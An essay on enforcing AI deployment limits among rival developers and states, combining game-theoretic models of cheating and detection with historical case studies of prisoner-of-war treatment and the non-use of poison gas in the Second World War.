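# Enforcing Limits on AI Deployment Between Rival Developers and States

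## Why rivals break limits, and what can make them comply

A deployment limit is a rule on where, how widely or for what purpose someone may run an AI system. A defence ministry might bar its forces from using software that selects and attacks targets without a human decision. A government might forbid developers to release a model publicly before outside testers have examined it. Several developers might agree to cap the computing capacity they give to AI systems doing AI research in-house. Each of these rules applies to a system that already exists. A limit on training applies while a system is being built, and might cap the number of arithmetic operations used to train it or restrict the abilities a developer may aim for.

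The parties that would have to keep such limits are mostly competitors. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell rival models, and the governments of the United States and China each want to avoid falling behind the other. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that a state that holds back alone may weaken its own industry and still face the same hazards from other states' systems. A court or regulator can compel competing developers within one country, but states have no common government above them. Keohane (1986), in *Reciprocity in international relations*, concluded from this that cooperation between states cannot depend on central enforcement and has to be compatible with each state looking after itself. Governments still cooperate to some extent, and game theory explains fairly precisely when they can.

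### Running a system and building one

Technically, deployment consists of inference, which means running a trained model to produce outputs. Inference is distinct from training in principle, but proposals often cover both. One hypothetical rule listed by Baker and colleagues would halt both further development and large-scale deployment of a model for as long as it posed unmanageable security risks. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from November 2026, focuses on development and proposes limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, becomes relative to people.

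A developer may use a model inside the company, a practice called internal deployment, for months before releasing it, or, as *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) notes, may never release it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) identifies automating AI research as one high-value internal use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) adds that an internal system can have powers no outside customer gets, such as write access to experimental code and the ability to launch training runs. A cap on automating AI research is awkward to classify because it limits deployment but also slows the building of the next model. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposes something close to such a cap in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wants legislation to include speed limits that prevent full recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems build their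 own successors.

Amodei has also ranked possible agreements between governments by difficulty, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). A ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the most feasible. An agreement to test models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on self-improvement harder still. Yet Amodei argues that a country would give up little strategic advantage by slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast". If he is right, much of the difficulty must come from something else, probably that outsiders can see a public release but not what a company runs on its own machines.

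### The temptation to cheat

The standard model of the problem is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two parties each choose whether to restrain themselves without knowing the other's choice. Each party has four possible payoffs, one for each combination of choices.

| | The rival restrains itself | The rival does not |
|---|---|---|
| **The party restrains itself** | R | S |
| **The party does not** | T | P |

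Two developers that have agreed to test every model for three months before release can face a prisoner's dilemma. If one is testing, the other can take the market by releasing now (T). If one has already released, the other only loses customers by waiting (S). Releasing early is therefore better for each developer whatever its rival does, so both rush (P), although each would prefer that both test (R). Any game with payoffs ordered T > R > P > S has this structure.

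That result holds for a single round. Rivals usually meet again, and the prospect of losing future cooperation can outweigh the gain from cheating today. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) summarises the general finding that repeated play can sustain cooperation if the players are patient enough and detect and punish cheating well enough. The payoffs determine how well they must do this, and a simple version of the repeated game gives the figure.

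Suppose a rival has a chance q of detecting any cheating at the end of each round, detection ends cooperation for good, and there are no false alarms. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a party puts on the next round compared with this one. A party earns R in every round if both it and its rival always restrain themselves. Weighted this way, its total is R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1−δ).

A party that cheats once earns T now. With probability q the rival finds out, and both earn P in every later round. With probability 1−q the rival notices nothing and the arrangement carries on at R. Cheating is therefore worth

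T + δ[qP + (1−q)R] / (1−δ).

Restraint is at least as good when R/(1−δ) is no smaller than this. Subtracting δR/(1−δ) from both sides leaves R ≥ T − δq(R−P)/(1−δ), and solving for q gives

q ≥ (1−δ)(T−R) / [δ(R−P)].

The numerator contains the immediate gain from cheating, T−R. The denominator contains what a caught cheater loses in every later round, R−P. A party that plans to cheat in every round until the rival catches it faces the same threshold. S does not appear in the formula, but it still affects whether the threat is believable, because a rival that discovers the cheating must prefer abandoning its own restraint (P) to continuing it alone (S).

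For illustration, suppose R = 3, P = 1 and δ = 0.9, so the threshold is (T−3)/18. If being the only cheater is worth T = 5, a detection chance of about 11% per round is enough to deter cheating. At T = 15, it takes about 67%. Above T = 21, even certain detection does not deter, because the cheater gains more in one round than it can lose in all the rounds after. At T = 50, for example, the formula gives 261%.

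Patience matters as much as the size of the prize. With T = 5, lowering δ from 0.9 to 0.5 raises the required chance of detection from 11% to 100%. A company close to running out of money, or a government convinced that the next two years will settle the whole contest, has a low δ because it has little future cooperation to lose.

The formula also lets the cheater keep its gain for the round in which the rival catches it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) drops that assumption. It models a pause on capability research, which limits building rather than deployment, but the temptation to cheat has the same structure. If the rival learns of a secret advance soon enough, it restarts its own programme and the cheater's payoff falls from T to P. With payoffs of T = 3.2, R = 2.5, P = 1.0 and S = 0.6, a detection chance of about 32% is enough to deter cheating. These payoffs are assumptions too,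 and Gan offers no evidence for the national values behind them. The model is more useful on timing. A follower six months behind would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped, but only 5.74 months after a two-year pause in which computing capacity kept growing. In this model, detection after the follower has caught up does not deter cheating. Even timely detection with a 32% chance only makes cheating unprofitable on average, and a country that cheated anyway would still escape detection in time 68% of the time. A government that fears the breach itself, and not just the incentive to commit one, would want a much higher chance of detection.

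### When cheating alone is not the best outcome

All of this assumes that T exceeds R. In a stag hunt, R exceeds T, so each party likes mutual restraint best and breaks the limit only because it expects the other to. The name comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag together, but who may each leave to chase a hare if they doubt that the others will stay. There are two stable outcomes, in which either everyone restrains themselves or no one does.

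Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence between the United States and China would be a game of this kind, which they call a trust dilemma. They start from the racers' premise that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. A system that could overpower the armed forces of great powers could also destroy the state that built it if that state lost control of it. Gaining such an advantage would also require very fast progress, which leaves little time to work out how to control the system. They add that a rival might go to war to stop the project, and that whoever ran a successful project could overturn democracy at home. Given these dangers, each state should prefer not to build superintelligence if it believes the other will not.

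Even modest distrust can lead a state to break limits that it would prefer both sides to keep. Suppose the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% chance of losing control, and that if it abstains, there is a 20% chance that China will build it. If the United States also considers Chinese dominance no better than extinction, it will build, because abstaining seems riskier.

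In a stag hunt, how much a party must trust its rival depends on the payoffs. With R = 3, T = 2, P = 1 and S = 0, again chosen only for illustration, a party does better to restrain itself if it sees more than a 50% chance that its rival will do the same. If restraining itself alone would be a disaster, say S = −8, that chance must be more than 90%. Verification helps by making each party more confident that the other will comply. It does not have to make cheating unprofitable, because a party that trusts its rival to comply already prefers to comply itself.

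This argument seems most plausible for the cap on internal AI research, because the developer would be the first to face a system it could not control. It looks weak for the other two examples. A company that skips a month of testing puts most of the risk on its customers and the public, and an army whose software picks targets puts most of it on the people its weapons might hit. The argument also depends on what each party believes about its own competence, since a developer that is sure it can control its system still faces a prisoner's dilemma. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) similarly says that a state will break an agreement if its better chances of winning outweigh the added risk of catastrophe. Two governments could weigh these differently for the same technology, in which case one would be playing a stag hunt against an opponent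 in a prisoner's dilemma.

### What "lacking reciprocal incentives" can mean

A common objection to limits on AI is that a rival has no reason to show restraint in return. This objection covers several situations that call for different remedies.

Sometimes retaliation would barely hurt the rival. In the formula, R−P is small, so the rival loses little if everyone abandons the limit. With T = 5, R = 3 and δ = 0.9, raising P from 1 to 2.5 raises the required chance of detection from 11% to 44%. At P = 2.9, no chance of detection is enough. In *James Morrow, Order Within Anarchy*, a short review of Morrow's book on compliance with the laws of war, the legal scholar Eric Posner describes the same problem. He summarises the main case for compliance as retaliation that outweighs the gain from a violation. Retaliation fails to deter when a rule puts one side at such a disadvantage that it would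 gain from discarding the rule even if the enemy did so too. A country short of soldiers might see a ban on autonomous weapons this way.

The rival may also stand to gain too much from breaking the limit. Once T−R is large enough, better detection no longer helps, as in the case of T = 50. The remaining options are to reduce the gain or make the breach harder to carry out. How large the gain is in AI is one of the main disputes about any agreement between states.

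When nobody can observe the rival, the chance of detection, q, is close to zero, and even a small gain from cheating is enough to tempt it to break the limit. Baker and colleagues note that looking at a company's public products would not reveal an AI disinformation operation or unsafe use of AI in research. Adding more checks does not necessarily raise q, because a cheater picks the route with the weakest check. If three routes to a violation carry detection chances of 90%, 80% and 10%, q is 10%.

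Some rivals never agreed to a limit. The calculation above assumed that a cheater would lose the other side's restraint. But if the other side has adopted its limit alone and means to keep it whatever happens, an outsider that ignores the limit collects T in every round and risks nothing. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reported that when Anthropic raised the idea of a pause in 2026, it said the leading labs would all need to take part and would need a credible way to show that they had slowed.

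### Five means of securing compliance

Reciprocity is the only means of securing compliance that needs nothing beyond the parties themselves. In *Reciprocity Without Retaliation* (Lieber Institute, 2026), an essay on the laws of war, the University of Manitoba political scientist Bryan Peeler distinguishes three forms. Specific reciprocity is direct exchange, restraint for restraint and violation for violation, as when Russia and Ukraine swap prisoners. In diffuse reciprocity, a state keeps the rules without expecting an immediate return from the enemy, because doing so builds its reputation and honours a commitment it shares with others. Peeler's example is the commander who tells troops to treat prisoners well because "that's what makes us different." Strategic reciprocity is restraint that serves a party's own legitimacy, alliances or later claims, even when the enemy does not return it.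 John McCain, a US senator and former prisoner of war, argued along these lines after the 11 September 2001 attacks, when others wanted to drop the Geneva protections for terrorist groups that did not observe them.

Only specific reciprocity matches the repeated game, in which each side can threaten to end cooperation. The law of war has moved away from it. The Geneva Conventions of 1949 bind states "in all circumstances", whatever the enemy does, but Peeler argues in the Lieber Institute's *Why Reciprocity Refuses to Die* (2025) that governments have continued to expect restraint in return. The treatment of prisoners in twentieth-century wars tests that expectation. A developer or state whose rival will not reciprocate can still practice diffuse or strategic reciprocity. These forms can explain why that party keeps a limit, but they give the rival no direct reason to adopt one.

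Reputation works through outsiders, such as customers, allies, voters and job seekers, who reward or punish a party for its conduct. Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which safety practice drew them to Anthropic, and reports that those companies then took much more interest in the practice.

Third-party enforcement comes from a court, regulator or other body that has authority over the rivals and can penalise any that break the rule. Signing an agreement does not by itself create this enforcement. In September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, but Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it is voluntary.

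Verification means gathering evidence on whether a party is complying, for instance through inspectors, whistleblowers or devices that monitor AI chips. It raises q but does not punish violations, so Baker and colleagues distinguish it from enforcement. They cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks compliance with nuclear agreements and mostly leaves states to act on what it finds.

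Denial of means takes away what a party would need to cheat, for example by withholding chips or by building chips that block forbidden workloads. It can work on a rival that has signed no agreement and has nothing to lose from retaliation, provided someone else controls the supply. Hardware that blocks violations would both verify compliance and enforce the limits. Baker and colleagues would want several parties to approve any enforcement action taken through it, because a party that controlled it alone could also use it against a rival that had kept the rules.

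## Prisoners of war: when restraint depends on the enemy's restraint

Two armies at war usually hold some of each other's soldiers. Each government can immediately hurt people the other wants back by cutting prisoners' rations or punishing them. In the repeated game, this makes R−P large for both sides. T−R is usually modest, because neglecting prisoners frees some food and guards but seldom decides a war. If specific reciprocity, the direct exchange of restraint for restraint, works anywhere in war, it should work for prisoners of war.

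In some historical cases, captors treated prisoners worse when the enemy could not easily retaliate. When Germany invaded Poland in 1939, the fighting was so one-sided that Germany had little fear of reprisals, and it treated Polish prisoners brutally. Allied care for German prisoners got worse at the end of the war, once Germany could no longer retaliate, although supply problems contributed too. Captors also have a reason to treat prisoners well that doesn't depend on reprisals. The political scientist James Morrow notes in *The Institutional Features of the Prisoners of War Treaties* (2001) that soldiers who hear of bad treatment in enemy camps are less willing to surrender, so they fight on even when their position is poor.

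### The shackling dispute, the Eastern Front and Japan

In August 1942 Allied troops, most of them Canadian, raided Dieppe, France. They broke the rules on prisoners by tying the hands of some Germans they captured, and the German army found out when it freed the men. Germany then bound the hands of Commonwealth prisoners, and Britain did the same to German prisoners, some of them in Canadian camps. Retaliation had so far only multiplied the violations, but neither side went on to anything more violent, and they eventually settled the dispute. Winston Churchill, the British prime minister, feared that British abuses could set off massacres of prisoners on both sides.

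Both governments had many men in enemy hands and wanted them back alive. Where a government cared less about its captured soldiers, the threat of retaliation carried less weight. Morrow gives these estimates of the share of prisoners who died in captivity during the Second World War:

| Prisoners | Captor | Died in captivity |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet | Germany | around 60% |
| German | Soviet Union | 15–33% |
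| US and Commonwealth | Japan | 27% |
| Japanese | Soviet Union | 10% |
| US and Commonwealth | Germany | 4% |
| German | US and Commonwealth | under 1% |

*Gaming the Laws of War*, legal scholar Adam Chilton's review of Morrow's later book, reports that about 100,000 prisoners from Western armies died in German camps, compared with more than 3 million Soviet prisoners.

Germany had ratified the 1929 Geneva Convention on prisoners. The Soviet Union had not signed it, because it objected to a provision that let captors treat officers and ordinary soldiers differently. As Chilton summarises Morrow's explanation, Western governments had shown that they would treat prisoners humanely and Germany reciprocated, whereas the Soviet Union had given no such sign. This is hard to accept as the whole explanation, and the missing Soviet signature looks more like an excuse than a cause. Morrow's data date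 the first German violation against Soviet prisoners to 22 June 1941, the day of the invasion, when there was no Soviet treatment of German prisoners to retaliate against. German troops also had orders to execute any captured commissar, the Communist Party's political officer in a Soviet unit, and Nazi racial doctrine shaped policy throughout the east.

The Soviet government also gave Germany little reason to treat Soviet prisoners as hostages. Under Stalin's Order 270 of August 1941, soldiers who surrendered were traitors, liable to execution when they came home, and their wives could be imprisoned. Germany could gain little by sparing men whose own government had disowned them, but it also gained little by abusing them. Conditions for Soviet prisoners in German mines were so bad that the Nazis had to improve their food and housing and shorten their hours to get useful work out of them.

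Japan taught its soldiers that anyone who surrendered was dead to the nation, so threatening Japanese prisoners would have put little pressure on its government. The United States also held few of them. It generally treated those prisoners as the treaty required, but Japan did not reciprocate. Japan refused the Red Cross access to soldiers it captured in the first months of the Pacific war, and the Allied governments did not learn how it was treating them until months or years later.

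Japan did use prisoners as hostages in one respect. Morrow's *Order within Anarchy* describes the Enemy Airmen Act of 1942, which classed air raids on Japan as violations of international law and punished captured crews with death or at least ten years in prison. Japan aimed to deter further raids by frightening American mothers and perhaps starting an anti-war movement, but the raids continued. On 15 August 1945, after hearing the emperor's broadcast announcing the surrender, a group of officers took seventeen captured American airmen outside Fukuoka and killed them with swords. The killings could no longer deter raids because the war was ending, which in terms of the repeated game meant that the officers expected no more rounds.

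### Morrow's data

These cases are extreme, so they are poor evidence of how often reciprocity works. Morrow studied that question with a data set covering interstate wars from the Boxer Rebellion, which began in 1899, to the Gulf War of 1991. The estimates below come from draft chapters of *Order within Anarchy* in IILJ's *Hauser Globalization Colloquium Fall 2009* (2009), a set of New York University law seminar papers, so the estimates in the finished 2014 book may differ somewhat. Morrow had already reported the same broad pattern in *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007).

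Each observation is one state's conduct towards one enemy on one issue, so France's treatment of German prisoners in the First World War and Germany's treatment of French prisoners are separate observations. Morrow and a team of research assistants left out opposing states that never fought each other, such as the United States and Bulgaria in that war, and treated armies under a single command as one. They covered nine issues: aerial bombing, armistices and ceasefires, chemical and biological weapons, civilians, cultural property, conduct at sea, prisoners, declarations of war, and the wounded.

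For each observation, the team scored the seriousness and frequency of violations from 1 to 4, multiplied the two scores, and grouped the results into four levels. Full compliance means no reported violations, and high compliance means minor violations or infrequent major ones. Low compliance means that major violations were frequent but the rule still had some force, and noncompliance means that it had none. For prisoners, killing men who try to surrender is a major violation, and failing to separate prisoners by nationality is a minor one. If the team had no evidence about one side's treatment of prisoners, it assumed that a few soldiers had killed prisoners against orders. If it had no evidence about either side, it dropped the pair.

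Of the 947 observations with evidence, 41% showed full compliance, 32% high compliance, 21% low compliance and 6% noncompliance. Morrow ranked eight of the issues by average compliance, leaving out declarations of war because they arise only at the start. From best to worst, the order was:

1. Chemical and biological weapons
2. Armistices and ceasefires
3. Conduct at sea
4. Aerial bombing
5. Cultural property
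6. The wounded
7. Prisoners of war
8. Civilians

The rules on prisoners rank second to last in compliance, although mutual hostage-holding should have put them near the top. Only six of 85 pairs of enemies had no violations by either side, though the 85 include pairs where the team had to assume violations by one side. Morrow's explanation is that compliance falls as individual soldiers get more opportunity to break a rule by themselves. Any soldier can shoot someone who is surrendering, for example, but soldiers can use gas only if their commanders issue it.

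The two sides' conduct tends to match. They had the same level of compliance in 580 of 1,066 observations and were no more than one level apart in over 90%. These scores describe a whole war and do not show who acted first, so Morrow also collected the dates of first violations. After one side's first violation, the other had almost a five-in-six chance of committing one on the same issue within five days, and a 95% chance within a month. Without such a provocation, the chance of a first violation within the first month of a war was about 15%. Retaliation would produce this pattern, but first violations would also occur close together if both armies started taking prisoners in the same battles.

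If each side reacts to the other, a simple comparison also exaggerates how strongly one side's conduct affects the other's. Morrow tried to correct for this by replacing the enemy's actual conduct with a prediction of it from other features of the war. He still found reciprocity in all twelve versions of this test, though he had few suitable variables for making the predictions.

### What ratification and democracy add

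In the raw data, joint ratification seems to make hardly any difference. States complied fully in 42% of cases where both sides had ratified the latest treaty on the issue and in 39% of other cases. Morrow argues that this comparison hides two opposing effects, because joint ratification encourages both sides to comply but also makes each respond more strongly when the other does not.

To measure how strongly states responded to an enemy's conduct, he compared a state's predicted conduct against an enemy with high compliance and against one that ignored the rule. When both sides had ratified, the gap was 26% larger for democracies and 43% larger for other states than when neither had. It was also more than twice as large as when only the state in question had ratified. Under joint ratification, a state's own conduct worsened by roughly one level if the enemy went from full compliance to noncompliance,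 about the same effect as changing the issue from chemical weapons to civilians.

Ratification also affected democracies and other states differently. Democracies that had ratified a treaty violated it less, even if the enemy had not ratified. Democracies that had not ratified had the worst record of any group, partly because they carried out most of the century's big bombing campaigns and no treaty on aerial bombing was ever in force. Leaving out bombing shrank this effect by about a third. Ratification made no real difference to non-democracies' compliance unless the enemy had ratified too. One possible reason for the difference is that voters punish leaders who break a public commitment. Chilton's survey experiment on public opinion, in *The Laws of War and Public Opinion*, found qualified support for the idea that democracies may comply when they expect reciprocity.

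The results are discouraging for a state considering unilateral restraint. Compliance was worst where only one side had ratified. Morrow found just seven cases in which a state chose to hold back while its enemy committed frequent major violations, and most of them concerned the treatment of the wounded. He infers from the poor record under one-sided ratification that unilateral restraint is a bad thing, which goes further than the evidence allows. A state that refuses to ratify is more likely to intend violations, so these wars may have gone badly because of that state rather than because its enemy had committed itself.

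The same difficulty affects the findings on joint ratification. Governments that already mean to treat prisoners well lose little by ratifying, and they would probably have behaved better than others even without a treaty. Morrow largely accepts this. In his theory, ratification screens states, separating those willing to live with a rule from those that are not. It can still change behaviour, because a government that will comply only if its enemy complies can treat the enemy's ratification as some evidence that it will. In a stag hunt, where each side prefers mutual restraint, that added confidence could be enough for both to show restraint. But the screen is imperfect. Iran and Iraq had both joined the treaties, and both broadly violated them in their war of the 1980s.

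Chilton argues in his review that if ratification is valuable because it reveals intentions, pressing reluctant governments to sign makes it less informative. He also argues that because 196 countries have now signed the 1949 Geneva Conventions, a signature no longer reveals much about any of them.

### What else predicts the abuse of prisoners

Another data set covers only the treatment of prisoners, in 79 interstate wars between 1898 and 2003. It rates each captor's abuse as low, medium or high, based on the worst of six practices: execution, torture, denial of legal rights, forced military service, hard labour, and poor housing and food. It leaves out states that captured no one. Coders working independently agreed about 70% of the time, so the ratings may contain considerable error.

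Captors were about three times as likely to commit high levels of abuse when they wanted to annex enemy territory, as Germany did in the Soviet Union, and about twice as likely in wars of attrition. An army that plans to keep conquered land has reason to fear enemy soldiers who might resist it. In a long war, food and guards are scarce and forced labour becomes more tempting. Democracies were less than half as likely as other states to commit high levels of abuse.

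The three usual explanations of prisoner abuse have less support. Cultural difference between the enemies, a rough proxy for seeing the other side as barbaric, had no statistically clear effect. Joint ratification was associated with less abuse, but the evidence was weak. The findings on retaliation were mixed. A state was more than twice as likely to commit high levels of abuse when its enemy did so too. Abuse also appeared lower when both sides held prisoners and could therefore retaliate, but this result narrowly missed even a lenient test of statistical significance. Governments do seem to respond to abuse with abuse of their own, but the prospect of retaliation may not reliably deter them from starting.

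That is a problem for any limit that depends on retaliation alone. A government bent on annexation may have expected the enemy's retaliation and accepted it. In at least eleven of the early, serious violations that Morrow's model did not predict, the violator stood to gain even if its victim responded in kind. Italy, for example, bombed Ethiopian civilians in 1935, when Ethiopia had too few aircraft to do the same.

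### How the 1949 Conventions changed the bargain

Older treaties on war often applied only if every state in the conflict had joined them. The law also accepted some reprisals, meaning otherwise unlawful acts done to make an enemy stop its own violations. After the Second World War, governments tried to make a state's duties independent of its enemy's conduct. Article 1, common to all four Geneva Conventions of 1949, commits states to respect the Conventions, and to ensure respect for them, "in all circumstances". The Conventions also ban reprisals against protected persons, who include prisoners, the wounded, and civilians in enemy hands.

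For prisoners, this was less of a change than it sounds. Peeler notes in *The Persistence of Reciprocity in International Humanitarian Law* that the 1929 Convention already contained the words "in all circumstances". It also prohibited reprisals against prisoners, but Germany and Britain still shackled each other's prisoners.

Banning reprisals removes the punishment that supports cooperation in the repeated game, so something else has to deter violations. Outside monitoring can help, and governments had already relied on it during the Second World War. A protecting power is a neutral state that looks after one warring country's interests in the territory of the other. Its representatives list the prisoners, carry their mail and check conditions in the camps. The Red Cross also does much of this work, especially when the two sides cannot agree on a protecting power. Neutral inspectors can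 raise the chance of detection, and their reports are easier to believe than either side's accusations. But the captor has to let them in, and a captor with the most to hide has the strongest reason to refuse, as Japan did.

War crimes trials are another substitute for reprisals. For the killings at Fukuoka, a military commission convicted 25 Japanese officers in December 1948 and sentenced nine of them to death. General Douglas MacArthur, who headed the occupation, commuted the death sentences in 1950. Trials punish the people responsible instead of prisoners who have done nothing. But trials of this kind require winning the war first, and one of the parties runs the court. Governments rarely hold them during a war because the enemy can retaliate against the prisoners it holds. The United States was cautious enough to wait until the war was over before executing German prisoners who had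 murdered fellow Germans in American camps.

The new rules may not have made captivity safer. In the data on the 79 wars, high levels of abuse were 44% more likely after 1949 than before, with other measured factors held constant. Much else about war changed in the same years, so the Conventions may not have caused the increase, but the figure does not support the view that they ended abuse.

### Prisoner status from Vietnam to *Hamdan*

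Peeler thinks the 1949 Conventions reshaped reciprocity without replacing it. In his Lieber Institute essay, he describes the ban on reprisals as redirecting the instinct to reciprocate away from retaliation and towards diffuse and strategic forms of reciprocity.

His book argues that states kept some reciprocity in the rules that decide who gets protection. Under the Third Geneva Convention, which deals with prisoners of war, for example, members of a militia or resistance group qualify for prisoner-of-war status only if the group meets several conditions, including that it follow the laws of war itself. A government can thus accept an unconditional duty to prisoners of war and still deny that a particular captive is one.

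Peeler expects the United States to use this freedom according to what an enemy can do to captured Americans. If an insurgent group holds many of them, or might, and seems likely to treat them badly, Washington would grant its fighters prisoner-of-war status in the hope of better treatment in return. If the group holds few or none, Washington would have little to lose by denying the status. In Vietnam, the United States gave Viet Cong captives the status even though the Viet Cong did not follow the rules, and Peeler attributes this to concern for Americans in enemy hands. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Bush administration denied it to Taliban and al-Qaeda captives. Some officials argued that groups which ignored the laws of war had no claim to protection under them.

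The contrast fits Peeler's theory, but two cases from one country cannot establish it. He reports that the officials who denied the status after 2001 had argued for such a policy for most of their public lives, so they might have denied it even if al-Qaeda had held hundreds of Americans. Their opponents, including John McCain, appealed to the strategic form of reciprocity.

In 2006 the Supreme Court settled part of the matter in *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld*, in which Salim Hamdan, a captive at Guantánamo Bay, challenged the military commission that was to try him. The Court held that Common Article 3, which sets minimum standards for conflicts that are not between states, applied to the conflict with al-Qaeda. It did not declare Hamdan a prisoner of war. Captives therefore keep these minimum protections however their own side behaves, but the fuller protections of prisoner-of-war status still depend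 partly on their group's conduct. Al-Qaeda could not enforce the minimum standards and had offered nothing in exchange for them. An American court imposed them on the American government, which suggests that a limit can survive without reciprocation from a rival if a state's own institutions can hold the state to it.

### What governments order and what soldiers do

A government can intend to comply and still fail. According to Morrow's 2001 article, a prisoner is in most danger between trying to surrender and reaching a holding area behind the lines. Even well-disciplined armies include soldiers who kill men trying to surrender, out of revenge or stress, or to avoid the trouble of guarding them. Local practices made this worse in the Second World War. German military law forbade soldiers to surrender until they had used up their ammunition, and Americans who had just advanced under that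 fire were often unwilling to accept their surrender. German soldiers often killed prisoners who carried German belongings because they assumed the prisoners had taken them from the dead.

When prisoners are killed, their government can see that they died but usually cannot tell whether anyone ordered it, a problem Morrow calls noise. If it retaliates for every killing, a few undisciplined soldiers can set off reprisals that neither government wanted. If it never retaliates, the enemy government can order killings and blame them on its troops. Under Morrow's theory, the two sides do better with a clear common standard, overlooking small breaches and answering large ones heavily, if irregularly. They also do better when each army punishes its own offenders, because it knows more about who did what and can discipline them without provoking the enemy. The treaties work roughly this way, although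 many offenders escape punishment.

Soldiers' conduct depends on what they expect from the enemy as well as on their orders. Morrow's *Order within Anarchy* describes an American medic on the river Roer who walked into the open wearing a red cross to fetch a wounded man. Soldiers on both banks shouted that they would hold their fire, and he brought the man back even though one German kept shooting. In the Pacific, another American medic thought a red cross on his helmet would only make him a target, and he carried a carbine. Carrying it also broke the rules, but he was responding to what he expected from the Japanese.

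Individual soldiers rarely produced the worst outcomes. The IILJ draft breaks down all the observations with violations, on every issue except declarations of war, by who was responsible:

| Source of violations | High compliance | Low compliance | Noncompliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual soldiers | 67% | 32% | 1% |
| State policy | 42% | 37% | 20% |

Enemies responded to violations by individual soldiers at least as strongly as to state policy. Morrow suggests this may be deliberate. Retaliation is unlikely to move a government that has already decided to abuse prisoners, but it may persuade a lax one to discipline its troops.

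## Poison gas: from a ban on use to a ban on possession

In Morrow's data, states complied best with the limits on chemical and biological weapons. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 bans the use of poison gas in war but lets countries make and store it. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 also bans possession, and international inspectors check that countries comply.

### The Geneva Protocol as a promise not to use gas first

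Both sides used gas in the First World War, killing around 90,000 soldiers. The peace treaty then forbade Germany to make or possess it, and Germany evaded the ban by testing gas at a secret site in the Soviet Union. The victors were reluctant to accept the same ban. *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (Zanders, 2026) traces the arguments at the League of Nations, the forerunner of the United Nations. Military advisers told the League in 1920 that gas was cruel, but no crueller than some other weapons if used only on combatants. They also thought that limits on peacetime production would not stop wartime use. But the French delegate René Viviani argued that nobody could prevent the use of gas without preventing its manufacture, which would be even harder than controlling guns. Many of the chemicals had ordinary commercial uses.

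The governments that met in Geneva in 1925 settled for a ban on use. The Protocol was barely a page long and did not provide for inspections. Its parties "agree to be bound as between themselves", which in Zanders's reading makes it a contract. A party could still use gas against an enemy that had not joined, or in reply to a gas attack by another party. Many governments stated this in reservations when they ratified. ProCon's *Geneva Protocol 1925* lists Britain and the Soviet Union among those that reserved the right to disregard the Protocol towards any enemy whose forces or allies broke it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's summary, *Geneva Protocol*, concludes that these terms turned the treaty into a no-first-use agreement.

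The Protocol thus made specific reciprocity part of the law. It also gave stockpiles a role in enforcement, since a country without gas could not threaten to retaliate with it.

### Why Britain and Germany did not gas each other

The main European powers entered the Second World War expecting gas attacks, and Britain had given most of its civilians masks. In a May 1942 broadcast, Churchill warned that if Germany used gas against the Soviet Union, Britain would use it on German cities. The National Interest's *Lessons From the Deadliest Chemical War (That Never Happenned)* argues that such deterrence, not moral scruple, kept British and German gas in storage.

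The repeated game supports that view. Soldiers under gas attack notice it at once, so the chance of detection, q, was close to 1. Masks limited what an attacker could gain against a prepared army, which kept T−R small. Retaliation against crowded cities would have been terrible, which made R−P large. With q at 1, restraint is the better choice as long as T−R is no more than δ(R−P)/(1−δ). For a fairly impatient government with δ = 0.5, that limit equals R−P, so it should use gas only if the advantage of surprise exceeds the harm from one round of mutual gas warfare.

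Germany had reason to think it could win such an exchange, because its chemists had discovered tabun and sarin, nerve agents far deadlier than anything the Allies had. But in 1943 Otto Ambros, a manager at the chemical company IG Farben, told Hitler that the Allies could probably make nerve agents too. Ambros was wrong, but his warning could still deter Hitler if Hitler believed it.

The Allies took a risk by shipping gas towards the front so that they could retaliate quickly. In December 1943 German bombers hit an American ship carrying mustard gas in the Italian harbour of Bari. The gas injured hundreds of people, dozens of whom died. Allied commanders knew that the gas was their own and kept the cause secret. If they had mistaken it for a German gas attack, they might have retaliated.

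A rival explanation is that Germany was not ready. Legro (2000) points out in *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?* that many of Germany's newest agents were not in deliverable form when the war began. Germany was soon winning without gas and running short of raw materials, so it gave gas a low priority. Legro also thinks that fear of retaliation significantly influenced at least the armed forces. Unreadiness best explains the early years, but by 1944 Germany had thousands of tonnes of tabun and still did not use it. The two explanations also overlap, because a government that expects retaliation has less reason to prepare for gas warfare.

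The third explanation, a moral taboo, fits the two leaders badly. Hitler's government murdered around a million people at Auschwitz with a cyanide gas. *The Military Conflict*, a University of Texas at Austin textbook page, lists the fact that gas temporarily blinded him in the First World War among historians' speculative explanations for his not using gas in battle. Churchill was more willing to use gas than *The Nazis Developed Sarin Gas but Hitler Was Afraid to Use It* suggests when it describes him as ready to do so only if the enemy did first. In 1940 Britain planned to spray mustard gas on German troops if they landed on its beaches. In July 1944, as German flying bombs fell on London, Churchill asked his military chiefs to study a gas attack on Germany and dismissed moral objections as absurd. The chiefs advised against it, in part because Germany would retaliate.

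The taboo is a more convincing explanation for restraint in the American case. The United States had signed the Protocol but did not ratify it until 1975, so no treaty bound it during the war. President Franklin Roosevelt nevertheless ruled out first use in 1943, and American forces did not use gas on Japanese troops dug into Pacific islands in 1945, when Japan could no longer do much to retaliate.

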